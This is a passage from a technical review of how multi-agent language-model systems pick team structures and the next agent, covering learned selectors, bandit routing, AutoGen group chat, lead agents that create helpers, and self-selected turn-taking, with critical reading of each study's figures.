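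To measure the selector's effect, Yu forced every SWE-bench task into the layered structure and kept the rest of the system, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. This change presumably also disabled the restarts, which add 1.6 points alone, so choosing well before work starts may add little more than a point.

The router reportedly agreed with the best choice in hindsight on 81.2% of tasks, but the reported figures are inconsistent. Yu reports that the router chose layers for 62% of SWE-bench tasks and 71% of tasks in HotpotQA, one of the question-answering sets, but the table behind the 81.2% shows it choosing layers for only 99 of 677 tasks.

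### Learning a selector from past runs

Yu wrote the routing rules by hand. In *DynaSwarm*, Leong and Wu (2025) trained a language model to choose a communication graph for each input. Leong withdrew the paper twelve days after posting it, and a larger group that included both authors then developed the idea further in *AMAS* (Leong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gives the full procedure.

The researchers start with a team of agents in which each possible link has an adjustable probability. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of links that lead to good answers on the training tasks. During training, the researchers save the versions of the graph with the best average scores. They then run each saved graph on every training task and rank the results.

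The selector, a language model with a small set of extra parameters, is trained on these rankings. It reads a task and a description of one graph, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Training teaches it to score the better graph in each pair above the worse one, with more weight on pairs that are further apart in the ranking. The pair ranked first and fourth gets a weight of 0.5, while the pair ranked first and second gets 0.29. When a new task arrives, the selector scores every candidate graph and the system runs the highest-scoring one.

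A pilot experiment with crossword puzzles motivated this approach. Four graphs had almost the same average scores, from 0.192 to 0.208, but the best graph changed from puzzle to puzzle. Picking the best one for each of the 15 puzzles shown would give an average of 0.30. That is too optimistic a target, because the highest of four noisy scores is usually above average even when the graphs are equally good. The selector can gain only from differences that would recur if the team attempted the same puzzle again, and one score per graph and puzzle is not enough to separate those differences from luck.

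Leong and colleagues report that the finished system beat single agents and fixed teams on all the benchmarks they tried. The backbone models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of Llama 3 and a small version of DeepSeek R1, all now old. Some of the tests were tiny, with only 25 crosswords or 20 programming problems.

A selector can also build a graph instead of choosing one from a list. *MetaGen* (2026) cites two examples: G-Designer, which generates the links between agents, and ARG-Designer, which adds agents and links one at a time to suit the task.

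### Learning from reward

Running every candidate on every training task takes a lot of compute. A contextual bandit avoids this by trying one candidate per task and learning only from that result. It has to balance using candidates that have worked well against trying those with few results so far.

*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a bandit algorithm to choose among six protocols, including voting, debate, and planning followed by execution. The program turns each request into a list of seven numbers, $x$, without needing a language model. One number is a constant, and the other six reflect the request's length, its number of question marks, whether it contains code, and words that suggest subtasks, reasoning or a factual lookup.

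For each protocol $a$, the bandit keeps a list of weights $\theta_a$ that predicts the reward from $x$, and a matrix $A_a$ that records which kinds of task it has tried with that protocol. It picks the protocol with the highest value of

$$\theta_a^{\top} x + \alpha \sqrt{x^{\top} A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the bandit tries the protocol on similar tasks, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. After the run, an evaluator scores the answer, and the bandit updates the chosen protocol's weights using

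$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} - 0.3 \times \text{relative cost}$$

Debate uses the most resources of any protocol, rated 1 on a relative scale, and voting uses a third as much. If debate produces an answer of quality 0.90 and voting produces one of quality 0.75, voting earns the higher reward, 0.65 compared with 0.60.

Over 400 tasks, the bandit's average reward was 0.708, compared with 0.669 for the best fixed protocol and 0.754 for an oracle that always made the best choice. The bandit therefore closed a little under half the gap between the best fixed protocol and the oracle. A version without access to the task features averaged only 0.628.

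These figures come from a simulation without any language-model calls. Chen and colleagues assigned each protocol a score for each type of task, based on trends in earlier research, and added random noise. They also made sure that each type had one clearly best protocol after costs. The simulation assumes that the best protocol differs between task types, and shows that a bandit can find the right one under that assumption.

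The trials with real models were much smaller, with ten questions per benchmark, and no protocol clearly beat the best single model. One recommendation drawn from earlier research was to use voting for math problems, but voting got six out of ten right while debate got nine. That difference may be noise, since versions of a team that were identical in practice differed by 17 percentage points on average in a single run. When the bandit learned from real results over 18 tasks, it settled mostly on one cheap protocol.

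### A pre-registered test on business tasks

Tuan (2026), in *Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the idea more strictly by recording predictions before running the experiment. The study covered 30 business tasks of five kinds. Four models attempted each task three times under each of four strategies, producing 1,440 outputs. The strategies were a single agent working alone, consensus (picking the most widely shared of several proposals), debate (agents arguing opposing positions before an arbiter), and synthesis (merging several proposals). A Claude Sonnet model scored every output from 0 to 1.

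The table compares the predicted strategy with the one that scored highest for each model.

| Kind of task | Prediction | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision under uncertainty | Consensus | Single | Consensus | Single | Debate |
| Conflicting goals | Debate | Single | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| New design | Synthesis | Consensus | Synthesis | Synthesis | Consensus |
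| Compliance check | Consensus | Single | Single | Single | Single |
| Unclear request | Synthesis | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Single |

The hypothesis failed, since the predicted strategy came first in 3 of 20 cases and random guessing would average 5. The best strategy also varied between models, so a rule learned on one model may not carry over to another.

Tuan nevertheless recommends routing by kind of task, because the predicted strategy always scored within 0.10 of the best. Tuan chose this standard after seeing the results, and it is too loose to support the recommendation. Debate, the predicted strategy for tasks with conflicting goals, scored lowest of the four strategies on those tasks for every model, but it still counted as a success because all four scored within about 0.06 of each other. A better test would compare the routing table with the best single strategy applied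 to every task.

On compliance checks, a single agent scored highest with all four models. Tuan examined 62 cases in which a team did noticeably worse, and the judge found incorrect citations of regulations or sanctions lists in all of them. Merging several answers apparently added legal material that the task did not require. When GPT-5.1 rescored a third of the outputs, the single agent remained best for three of the models, but consensus scored higher for the OpenAI model.

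### What the request cannot reveal

All these selectors choose a structure based on the request and experience with earlier tasks, but some of what determines the right structure appears only once the agents start working. In the bug-fixing example, the model that splits up the task may assume that two changes are independent, but the first patch may show that both depend on the same function. Yu mentions, as future work, changing the structure during execution when partial results reveal such a connection. The 45% rule has a related limitation because it uses a success rate averaged over many tasks, and whether one agent can handle a particular task may not be clear until it has tried.

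A small calculation shows what this can cost. Suppose a single agent solves 60% of a certain kind of task at a cost of 1, while a team solves the same tasks and three quarters of the rest at a cost of 4. If nothing in the request separates the easy tasks from the hard ones, a selector has to treat them all alike. It can solve 60% at a cost of 1 or 90% at a cost of 4. A system that tries the single agent first, checks the answer and calls the team only after a failure also solves 90%, at an average cost of

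$$1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.6$$

The saving depends on a reliable check that uses few resources. If the check accepts wrong answers, the team never gets to correct them. If the request does reveal which tasks are hard, a selector can send those straight to the team and the rest to the single agent. This uses an average of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2$ units per task, less than trying the single agent on every task first.

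Outside conditions can also change during a run, as when a website goes down or another program edits a file. Chen and colleagues note that their benchmarks score only the final answer and leave out such failures, long tasks with many tool calls, and points where a person must approve the next step. A selector that performs well on short, self-contained questions may therefore do worse on longer work, where it is harder to predict from the request what the agents will run into.

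## Prompting a language model to pick the next agent

The simplest way to choose the next agent during a run is to prompt a language model. Before each turn, the program gives the model the conversation so far and a list of the agents, and the model replies with the name of the next agent. In the notation used earlier, the policy $\pi$ is an ordinary language model plus a prompt. This policy needs no training, and a developer can change it by editing a few sentences. However, it adds a model call to every turn.

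### AutoGen's group chat

AutoGen is an open-source framework for building multi-agent systems. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGen*, described its "dynamic group chat", in which a manager repeats three steps:

1. Select a speaker.
2. Collect that agent's reply.
3. Send the reply to all the other agents.

Because of the last step, every agent has the same record of the conversation, and only the speaking order is left open.

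The manager has a lot to read. Suppose each turn adds $L$ tokens to the record. Before turn $t$, the record contains $(t-1)L$ tokens, and both the manager and the chosen speaker read all of it. Over $T$ turns, the manager reads

$$L\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (T-1)) = \frac{L\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

Over ten turns of 500 tokens each, the manager reads 22,500 tokens, and so do the speakers combined. Choosing the speaker this way therefore doubles the number of tokens read, although the manager writes only a name.

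Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of selection prompt. The task-only prompt listed the agents' roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task. The other was phrased as a role-play, which they thought made the model give more weight to the conversation and to which role suited the next step.

The prompts were compared on 12 hand-written tasks, such as working out the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest. The group had an engineer, a critic, an agent that ran code and a stand-in for the user. A simpler system had only an assistant and the stand-in.

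| System | Solved, GPT-3.5 | Solved, GPT-4 | Calls per task, GPT-3.5 | Calls per task, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 8 | 9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Group chat, task-only prompt | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Group chat, role-play prompt | 9 | 11 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The role-play prompt solved two or three more tasks than the task-only prompt, but with 12 tasks this could easily be chance. It also used slightly more calls than the task-only prompt. Wu and colleagues concluded that the role-play prompt led to more successes and fewer calls, but it used fewer calls only when compared with the two-agent system.

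The pilot's models are long out of date. Even with newer models, the pilot could not show whether choosing the speaker helped, because it did not include a comparison in which the same four agents spoke in a fixed order.

A program can also change the speaker without prompting a model. In another AutoGen experiment, one agent proposed actions in a simulated household and a second carried them out. A third supplied basic facts, such as the need to pick up an object before examining it. It spoke at the start and whenever the first agent proposed the same action three times in a row. With GPT-3.5, adding the third agent raised the average success rate from 54% to 69%. Some of the gain may have come from the facts given at the start, but the rule for detecting repetition took almost no computation.

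### Choosing a phase as well as a speaker

Chen, You and colleagues (2024), in *Internet of Agents*, gave the model more structure by adding a state machine, which is a fixed set of phases with rules for moving between them. A group chat is always in one of five phases:

- Discussion, in which the agents talk.
- Synchronous assignment, in which an agent gets a task and the chat waits for the result.
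- Asynchronous assignment, in which an agent gets a task and the chat continues.
- Pause, in which the chat waits for tasks assigned earlier.
- Conclusion, which ends the work with a summary.

Let $p_t$ be the current phase and $M_t$ the messages so far. The model chooses the next phase and the next speaker together:

$$(p_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) = f(M_t, p_t)$$

The options include more than a list of names, but each phase limits what can happen next. For example, during a pause, no agent speaks until the outstanding tasks are finished. The current speaker's model chooses the next speaker and includes that name in its message, so there is no separate manager.

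Agents can also bring in other agents. In an example about writing a research paper, the literature search agent decides it needs help with PDF files, so it searches a directory of agents and opens a smaller chat with a PDF specialist.

The results are from GPT-4 and are now dated. On GAIA, a set of 165 practical questions that require web searches and other tools, Internet of Agents scored 40.0% and AutoGen 39.4%, a difference of one question. It did better on 153 open-ended requests, where it coordinated two existing agents, AutoGPT and Open Interpreter. A judge model rated its answers above AutoGPT's in 76.5% of cases and above Open Interpreter's in 63.4%.

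That improvement was expensive. Internet of Agents cost $0.99 per request, while AutoGPT alone cost $0.39 and Open Interpreter $0.16. Conversation between the agents accounted for $0.53 of the total, and Chen and colleagues found that removing repetition by hand would have cut that part to $0.28. After the agents assigned several tasks asynchronously, the model sometimes failed to recognize that it should switch to the pause phase, and the agents kept rephrasing what they had already said.

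### Lead agents that create helpers

In many current systems, a lead agent creates its helpers during the run instead of choosing from an existing team. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this as increasingly common in commercial products and cites two of Anthropic's 2026 announcements, on managed agents and on dynamic workflows in its programming tool Claude Code. The lead delegates work, sometimes to several helpers at once, and combines their results.

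Claude Code's helpers each have their own instructions, tool permissions and separate context, meaning the text the model can see. But Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, point out that developers usually define these helpers in advance as fixed specialists. Their own system, AOrchestra, creates a helper for each subtask by specifying four things:

- the instruction, which sets the subtask and what counts as success
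- the context, which contains relevant findings from earlier steps
- the tools the helper may use
- the model that runs it

The lead can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. It never searches the web or runs a command itself. A helper returns a summary of its results, any useful files or references, and any error messages. The lead then decides what to do next, with a limit of ten attempts.

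One GAIA question was how many figures in a set of Chinese zodiac animals, shown in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, had a visible hand. The lead's first instruction included catalogue numbers that the model had guessed, which belonged to unrelated works. In its second instruction, the lead suggested a different set and warned the helper not to use the earlier numbers.

The fifth helper found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves before it ran out of time, and the lead passed this finding to the sixth. By the seventh attempt, the lead's tentative answer was 11. It requested further checks, then gave that answer, which was correct, on the tenth attempt. The run cost $3.06. All the helpers used the same model, so the lead mainly adapted their instructions and the information they received.

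The table shows the percentage of tasks that AOrchestra and four other systems, all using Gemini 3 Flash, solved on the first try. ReAct is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are agent frameworks.

| System | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.1 | 28.6 | 64.0 |
| OpenHands | 66.1 | 31.4 | 48.0 |
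| mini-SWE-agent | 58.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 32.9 | 22.0 |
| AOrchestra | 80.0 | 52.9 | 82.0 |

These are large gains, but they depend on which model the helpers use. With DeepSeek-V3.2 helpers, AOrchestra scored 76% on SWE-bench Verified, below mini-SWE-agent's 84%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 helpers, it beat Claude Code on Terminal-Bench by one task out of 70. Some baselines may also have been running badly. Claude Code scored only 25% on SWE-bench Verified even with Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models, while ReAct scored 63% with the same model.

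AOrchestra was also about eleven times as expensive as a single ReAct agent on GAIA with Gemini 3 Flash, at $0.79 per question. The scores therefore do not show how much of the gain came from delegation and how much from extra computation.

When Ruan and colleagues replaced the Gemini lead with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and kept Gemini as the helper, accuracy on GAIA fell from 80.0% to 57.0%. Training the small model on examples of good delegation raised accuracy to 68.5%. The quality of the lead clearly matters, although the weaker lead also spent less than half as much per question.

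The lead's prompt can be improved without training the model. Over five rounds, Ruan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review batches of six runs and rewrite the lead's instructions. In a version where the lead could choose its helpers' models, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The accuracy gain amounts to five questions, so the saving is more noticeable.

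### What the controller needs

A prompted controller needs a readable state, accurate descriptions of the agents, some indication of whether the last step succeeded, and a way to stop. Without these, even a capable model may not reach the break-even accuracy $q$, above which choosing the next agent beats following a fixed order.

A readable state contains what matters for the next decision and leaves out the rest of the record. AOrchestra's lead agent sees a history of subtasks with their status, results and key findings. This history has to be complete enough to act on. On Terminal-Bench, for example, every helper starts on a fresh copy of the computer, so the lead must pass on the successful steps for the next helper to repeat.

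Ruan and colleagues used 50 GAIA questions to test how much context helper agents should receive. They report 86% accuracy when helpers received only an instruction, 84% when they also received the lead agent's entire context, and 96% when the lead selected the relevant parts. However, their scores for each difficulty level imply overall accuracies of 84%, 84% and 92%. By those figures, selecting the context produced four more correct answers out of 50, which is encouraging but not strong evidence.

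The controller also needs information about what each agent can do. Chen and colleagues tested the search function in Internet of Agents with 625 tasks and 1,500 invented agent profiles. The search found the intended agents 41.4% of the time, or 64.9% if any of the ten most similar profiles counted as a match. Some of the other agents it found may have been suitable, but choosing from a large directory is evidently harder than choosing between two agents, such as an engineer and a critic.

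The controller can't judge the last step only from a helper's report that it has finished. In AOrchestra, helpers report whether their work is done or only partly done, and the lead's prompt tells it to check this report against the original task. For example, if the task mentions keyboard interruptions, the lead should check that the helper tested them. Test results provide much of this information in programming, but an open-ended discussion may have no equivalent, so the controller has to judge from the conversation.

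A language model prompted to pick the next agent may misjudge the discussion. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could predict, one round ahead, that a group of agents was about to agree too early. GPT-4.1-mini read the conversation and was right in 53% of debates, while never giving a warning would have been right in 56%. A small statistical model that saw only the agents' answers and confidence ratings was right in 66%. A stronger language model might do better, but a controller could also use the answers and confidence ratings directly.

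Finally, the controller needs a way to end the run. In the AutoGen pilot, the two-agent system failed to terminate properly on nine of the 12 tasks with GPT-3.5 and on three with GPT-4, while neither group chat had this problem. AOrchestra has an explicit finish action, and its prompt shows how many attempts are left. A limit on attempts prevents endless runs, but it cannot stop the controller from finishing too early.

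### How lead agents fail

ClawArena-Team tests how well a model can lead a team. It has 41 scenarios in fields such as law, medicine and engineering, with 258 rounds of questions. The lead can read only text and has direct access to only some of the files, so it needs helpers to examine images, listen to recordings and read the other files. Some files change before 44 of the rounds. All leads use the same helpers, which run on Gemma 4 models. Programs check the results.

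Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models as leads. Claude Fable 5 did best, passing 74.4% of rounds, and the next ten models passed between 56.6% and 69.8%. But almost no run passed every round of a scenario, whichever model led.

This full-pass rate is a demanding measure. A scenario has about 6.3 rounds on average, so a lead that passed each round with an independent probability of 0.744 would complete only

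$$0.744^{6.3} \approx 0.16$$

of the scenarios without a mistake. The actual rate was lower still, probably because every scenario contains deliberate traps. The test also measures more than delegation, since the lead has to combine the helpers' findings into a correct answer.

Some lead agents took shortcuts. In a smart-home scenario, one lead relied on a written transcript that gave the wrong humidity reading instead of having a helper check the original. When leads created image or audio helpers, they nearly always gave them the right kind of file. More often, leads failed by not calling a specialist at all.

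Leads also failed to update their conclusions when the files changed. In a product-launch scenario, a lead acknowledged a pending correction in the conversation but never applied it to the document it was preparing. A readable state is therefore not enough if the controller adds new information without revisiting its earlier conclusions.

Most leads also gave helpers more access than they needed. On average, helpers opened fewer than half of the files available to them, whichever model led. The extra access did not improve the results. It can fill a helper's context with irrelevant material, and it increases the damage a misbehaving helper could do.

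More expensive lead models did not reliably lead better. Claude Fable 5 cost about $93 for the whole benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $24 and passed 69.8% of rounds, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.70 and passed 58.9%. These figures come from one run per model and exclude the cost of the helpers.

### Failures in debates and open-source projects

A larger study of failures looked at debates, most of which had no lead agent. Pitre and colleagues collected 3,211 failed runs that lasted more than one round, on tasks including medical questions, finance and programming. They found a moderator or hierarchy failure in 1,379 of them (42.9%). A run could have several kinds of failure, so this does not mean that the moderator caused 42.9% of the wrong answers.

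It is also not a count of badly chosen speakers. In the standard debates, the moderator stepped in only to pick the final answer if the agents had not agreed by the end. Other runs had a supervisor that asked questions and gave guidance throughout.

Moderator or hierarchy failures were less common in successful debates (12.0%) than in failed debates (42.5%) on the same six datasets. The researchers labelled the two groups using different procedures, which may explain some of the gap. In comparisons on the same questions, adding a hierarchy made agents less likely to switch back and forth between answers but did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate. Access to relevant documents had a much greater effect, reducing the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two question-answering datasets.

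Problems with choosing agents also appear in open-source software. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) examined 944 problem reports and feature requests from 21 projects. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, with 22.0% of the total.

This category includes agent selection faults, in which the system picks an unsuitable agent or fails to delegate. One user of the CrewAI framework reported that the manager model was not passing queries to the other agents. Other reports described tasks repeating in a loop and programs that kept running after an agent had signalled the end.

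The two most common problems in the category were faulty handoffs between agents, with 62 reports, and steps running in the wrong order, with 40. Rehman and colleagues counted reports, so their figures do not show how often these systems fail in use. The figures do suggest that developers need more than a good selection prompt, since the surrounding program also has to carry out the choice correctly.

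### Getting messages to the right agent

Even if a controller chooses the right agent, the message still has to reach it. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tests this step separately. Each agent receives a coded message that only one other agent can decode. It knows which agent that is but can write only to its immediate neighbours, so others may have to relay the message and return the decoded text. The links are fixed and there is no controller, so the minimum number of model calls can be calculated.

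The table shows results for 25 agents linked in a star or a chain, when messages had to follow a fixed format. The success rate is the percentage of agents that recovered their own message.

| Model | Success, star | Success, chain | Calls, chain (minimum 624) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 91% | 1,248 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 87% | 581 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 85% | 601 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 55% | 553 |
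| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 36% | 549 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 5% | 159 |

Most of these models had no trouble with the star, but all did worse on the chain. A request on the chain takes 25 transmissions on average, including the return journey. If each transmission had a 1% chance of failing, only $0.99^{25} \approx 78\%$ of requests would succeed. Some runs used fewer than the minimum number of calls because messages were lost, while GLM-5.2 used twice the minimum because 45% of its messages were duplicates.

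Free-form messages helped some models and hurt others. Kostromin and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on the chain rose from 55% to 96% when it could write in ordinary language. On a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, Gemma 4 31B's success rate fell from 89% to 77%.

A lead agent connects directly to each of its helpers in a star network, so a capable model should usually be able to deliver its instructions. Systems that pass work through a long chain of agents have more chances to lose a message, even when every agent knows where it should go.

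## Agents that decide for themselves whether to speak

Designers can let agents decide for themselves whether to speak, instead of using a central selector such as AutoGen's, which chooses the next agent based on the conversation. Each agent judges whether it has something to add, and a simple rule determines what happens when several want to speak or none do. This is still runtime adaptation, because the turn order depends on the state.

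The main argument for letting agents decide when to speak is that they may have information a central selector lacks. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) describes a system in which each helper agent covers a different group of files. The main agent posts a request on a shared board, and any helper that can contribute replies. In one example, three of eight did. The main agent therefore doesn't need an accurate directory of what each helper covers. If no helper can contribute, the main agent rewords the request, and eventually it searches the files itself. This advantage disappears if all the agents share the same model, tools and record of the conversation, because none of them has private information.

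### The rules of human turn-taking

In 1974, Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, pioneers of the study of conversation, used recordings of everyday talk to work out how people take turns without a chairperson. Nonomura and Mori (2024), in *Who Speaks Next?*, summarize their rules, which apply in this order:

1. If the current speaker selects someone, for example by asking them a question, that person has the right and the obligation to speak next.
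2. Otherwise, anyone may start speaking, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue.

The first rule often involves an adjacency pair, two utterances that belong together, such as a question and its answer or an invitation and its acceptance. The second rule depends on timing, since people can hear when someone else has started speaking. Language-model agents produce text only when a program calls them, so the program needs another way to decide which agent gets the turn.

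### A murder mystery with bids

Nonomura and Mori used a rating as the substitute. Their agents play a murder mystery, a role-playing game in which each player has a character with secrets and tries to identify the murderer or, if playing the murderer, to avoid detection. Each turn works as follows:

1. Every agent privately writes a thought about what to say or do next, chooses to speak or listen, and rates the importance of its contribution from 0 to 9.
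2. If the previous message addressed a particular agent, that agent speaks, whatever the ratings.
3. Otherwise, the agent with the highest rating speaks, out of those that chose to speak. The program breaks ties at random. If every agent chose to listen, the previous speaker continues.
4. The speaker writes a message that everyone can read, while the other agents store their thoughts privately.
5. A language model checks whether the message requires a response from a particular agent. If it does, that agent gets the next turn and an instruction to respond.

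For example, if Kozue asks Masato where he was last night, Masato speaks next even if Yukiko gives her own thought a 9.

Nonomura and Mori compared the full system with one that used only the ratings and one in which all four agents spoke once per round in random order. They generated 50 ten-turn conversations with each of the three. GPT-4o wrote the messages and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the private thoughts; both models are now old.

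With ratings alone, one agent often monopolized the conversation. In one example, Kozue spoke five times in a row, asking new questions before anyone could answer the previous ones. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated these conversations lower than the random-order ones for coherence, cooperation and diversity. The full system did better, usually producing about one message per conversation that disrupted the dialogue, compared with one to eight for the other versions. It also typically earned about 8 points for sharing clues and making deductions, while the others earned about 4.

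The researchers scored their own system, and ten turns is short for a murder mystery. The comparison between versions is still informative, because the full system matches the ratings-only version except in how it handles questions. Most of the benefit came from making agents answer when addressed, and self-selection without that rule was worse than a random speaking order.

### What a bid should measure

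Let $b_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s rating in state $s$. When nobody has been addressed, the program picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_i \, b_i(S_t)$$

from the agents that want to speak. This matches the best policy if the agent with the highest rating also has the highest $Q(s,i)$, the average result of calling it next. To achieve this, the agents have to rate themselves on a common scale without seeing one another's thoughts.

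Suppose Kozue's contribution deserves a 5 and Masato's a 6, but Kozue's agent adds two points to every rating. Kozue wins by 7 to 6, and will keep winning unless someone else's contribution is at least two points better. A rule that requires agents to answer questions reduces the effect of this bias, because it sometimes overrides the ratings.

Bidding also takes more computation than central selection. Each message in the murder mystery takes seven model calls, compared with two in AutoGen's group chat. Four produce the agents' thoughts, one writes the message, one checks whom it addresses, and one extracts facts for long-term memory. The agents can think in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the number of calls.

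Deciding well whether to speak helps little if the program allocates turns badly. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang and Lee, 2026) simulated town hall discussions about compulsory solar panels. After every message, each agent rated factors such as its tension with others' views and the social risk of speaking, then decided whether to request a turn. If several did, the program chose the one with the shortest estimated thinking time.

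A rise of 0.1 in tension, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied the odds of requesting a turn by about 4.3, while the same rise in social pressure reduced them to about a quarter. One model produced both the ratings and the requests, so these links may show only that its answers were consistent. Yang and Lee found that, among agents that wanted to speak, the ratings had little effect on who got the turn and the allocation rule mattered much more. In a task-solving team, choosing the fastest agent would likewise ignore how useful each contribution might be.

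### Predicting a speaker and choosing a useful one

Another approach is to predict who would speak next in a human conversation and call the corresponding agent. However, a prediction can correctly name the next speaker even if the controller wouldn't improve the result by calling that agent. For example, in a meeting where the manager comments on every report, "the manager" is usually a correct prediction but a poor choice if only the engineer knows why a test failed.

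Predicting who will speak next can also be difficult. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on online group chats in which only 5% of messages addressed a particular person and anyone could answer the rest. The models saw the last five messages. The table shows how often they were correct; random guessing would be correct 12.7% of the time.

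| Model and task | Open to anyone | Addressed to one person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, name the next speaker | 12.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o, reason first, then name the speaker | 18.7% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, name the next speaker | 15.6% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, give a name or "anyone" | 85.3% | 76.5% |

When people selected themselves, models could barely predict who would speak next, and GPT-4o did no better than chance. The last row shows that a model could still recognize when anyone was free to speak. Liu and colleagues argue that the decision to speak depends on people's private thoughts and motivation, which the transcript doesn't contain.

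More recent evidence seems to point the other way. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of four-person meetings about a design project. Twelve people watched two of the meetings and guessed who would speak after each utterance. They could name several candidates, so the researchers used an F1 score, which rewards including the right person and penalizes extra names. On turns where the speaker changed, the people scored 60.1%, and Qwen3-14B, a language model that saw only text, scored higher.

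The two findings are compatible because the meetings were easier to predict. About half the utterances in the two meetings addressed one person, and Fukuda and colleagues did not report results separately for turns open to anyone. The participants had set roles in the design team, and the model could read up to about five minutes of earlier conversation. On a larger set of ten meetings, removing the earlier conversation reduced Qwen3-14B's score from 51.1% to 36.9%.

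The comparison also understates human ability, because the raters were not native English speakers and had to remember the earlier conversation, while the model could reread it. The raters did better than the models at telling whom a speaker was addressing and whether someone else would speak next.

One of Qwen3-14B's explanations shows why a model that accurately predicts the next speaker may still be bad at choosing who should speak. The model predicted A or B on the grounds that participant A had been leading the meeting and C had said little recently. That forecast is reasonable, but a team run this way would keep calling on the agents that already speak the most, and if C has the missing information, the team may never hear it.

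### Speaking when a thought is good enough

Liu and colleagues proposed Inner Thoughts, in which an agent works out what it could say and then decides whether to say it. A new message or a ten-second pause prompts the agent to retrieve relevant memories and write several short thoughts. A language model considers reasons for and against expressing each thought, then rates it from 1 to 5. The rating criteria include relevance, urgency, originality and whether others have had a chance to speak. They are based on 24 people's explanations of why they spoke or stayed silent in group chats.

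What happens next depends on who has the floor:

- If someone has addressed the agent, it expresses its highest-rated thought.
- If the floor is open, it speaks if its best thought reaches a threshold. Otherwise it may give a quick reaction or stay silent.
- If someone has addressed another participant, it interrupts only if its best thought reaches a separate interruption threshold.

Ten people compared 50 pairs of simulated casual conversations. In 82% of the pairs, they preferred Inner Thoughts to a system that predicted the next speaker and wrote a reply from a fixed character description. Inner Thoughts changed what the agents said as well as when they spoke, so better timing may explain only part of this preference. The raters judged how natural the conversations felt, and the agents had no task to complete.

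A later test of the method was less favourable. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves, and added criteria such as the risk of revealing a secret. The adapted method was compared with a simpler system that always spoke when addressed, stayed silent when someone else was addressed, and spoke with a probability of 30% when no one was addressed.

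Ten people watched 60 games in total. The adapted system had higher average ratings on all six measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people preferred the simpler system, three preferred the adapted one and three had no preference. Some praised the adapted system's arguments, but the most common complaint was that players didn't answer questions. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that slow responses caused this, since their method needed five model calls in a row and the simpler one needed two.

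### Speaking too early

Agents also have to judge when they have heard enough. *When2Speak* (2026) introduces conversations for training models to make this judgment and cites earlier evidence that models need explicit training to do it well.

*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) uses a guessing game in which one agent describes a secret word in small chunks and the listener may interrupt after each chunk to guess. Without interruptions, a team with a Llama-3.1-8B listener succeeded 74.3% of the time and generated 346 tokens per game. When a prompt let the listener decide when to interrupt, success fell to 50.0% and tokens rose to 461 per game. The listener guessed too early, so the game needed more rounds.

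The researchers then simulated how conversations would continue after interruptions at different points. They labelled an interruption as good if it reduced total tokens without lowering the score, and trained the listener on these labels. The trained listener restored the success rate to 74.3% and used 262 tokens. Across three tasks, training reduced tokens by 32.2% compared with conversations without interruptions. However, telling the speaker to be concise achieved a 75.3% success rate with 277 tokens in the guessing game, so most of the token reduction in that game didn't require training.

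### A fixed order with self-chosen roles

The largest study of self-organizing agents gives them control over their roles and participation, but not over the speaking order. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports more than 25,000 runs covering 20,810 configurations, with eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols. The main comparison involves four of these protocols:

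| Protocol | How the agents work | Pilot score | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, then the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, read all earlier outputs, and choose a role or abstain | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce their intended roles, then all make final decisions | 0.510 | Not reported |
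| Shared | All agents choose and act at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

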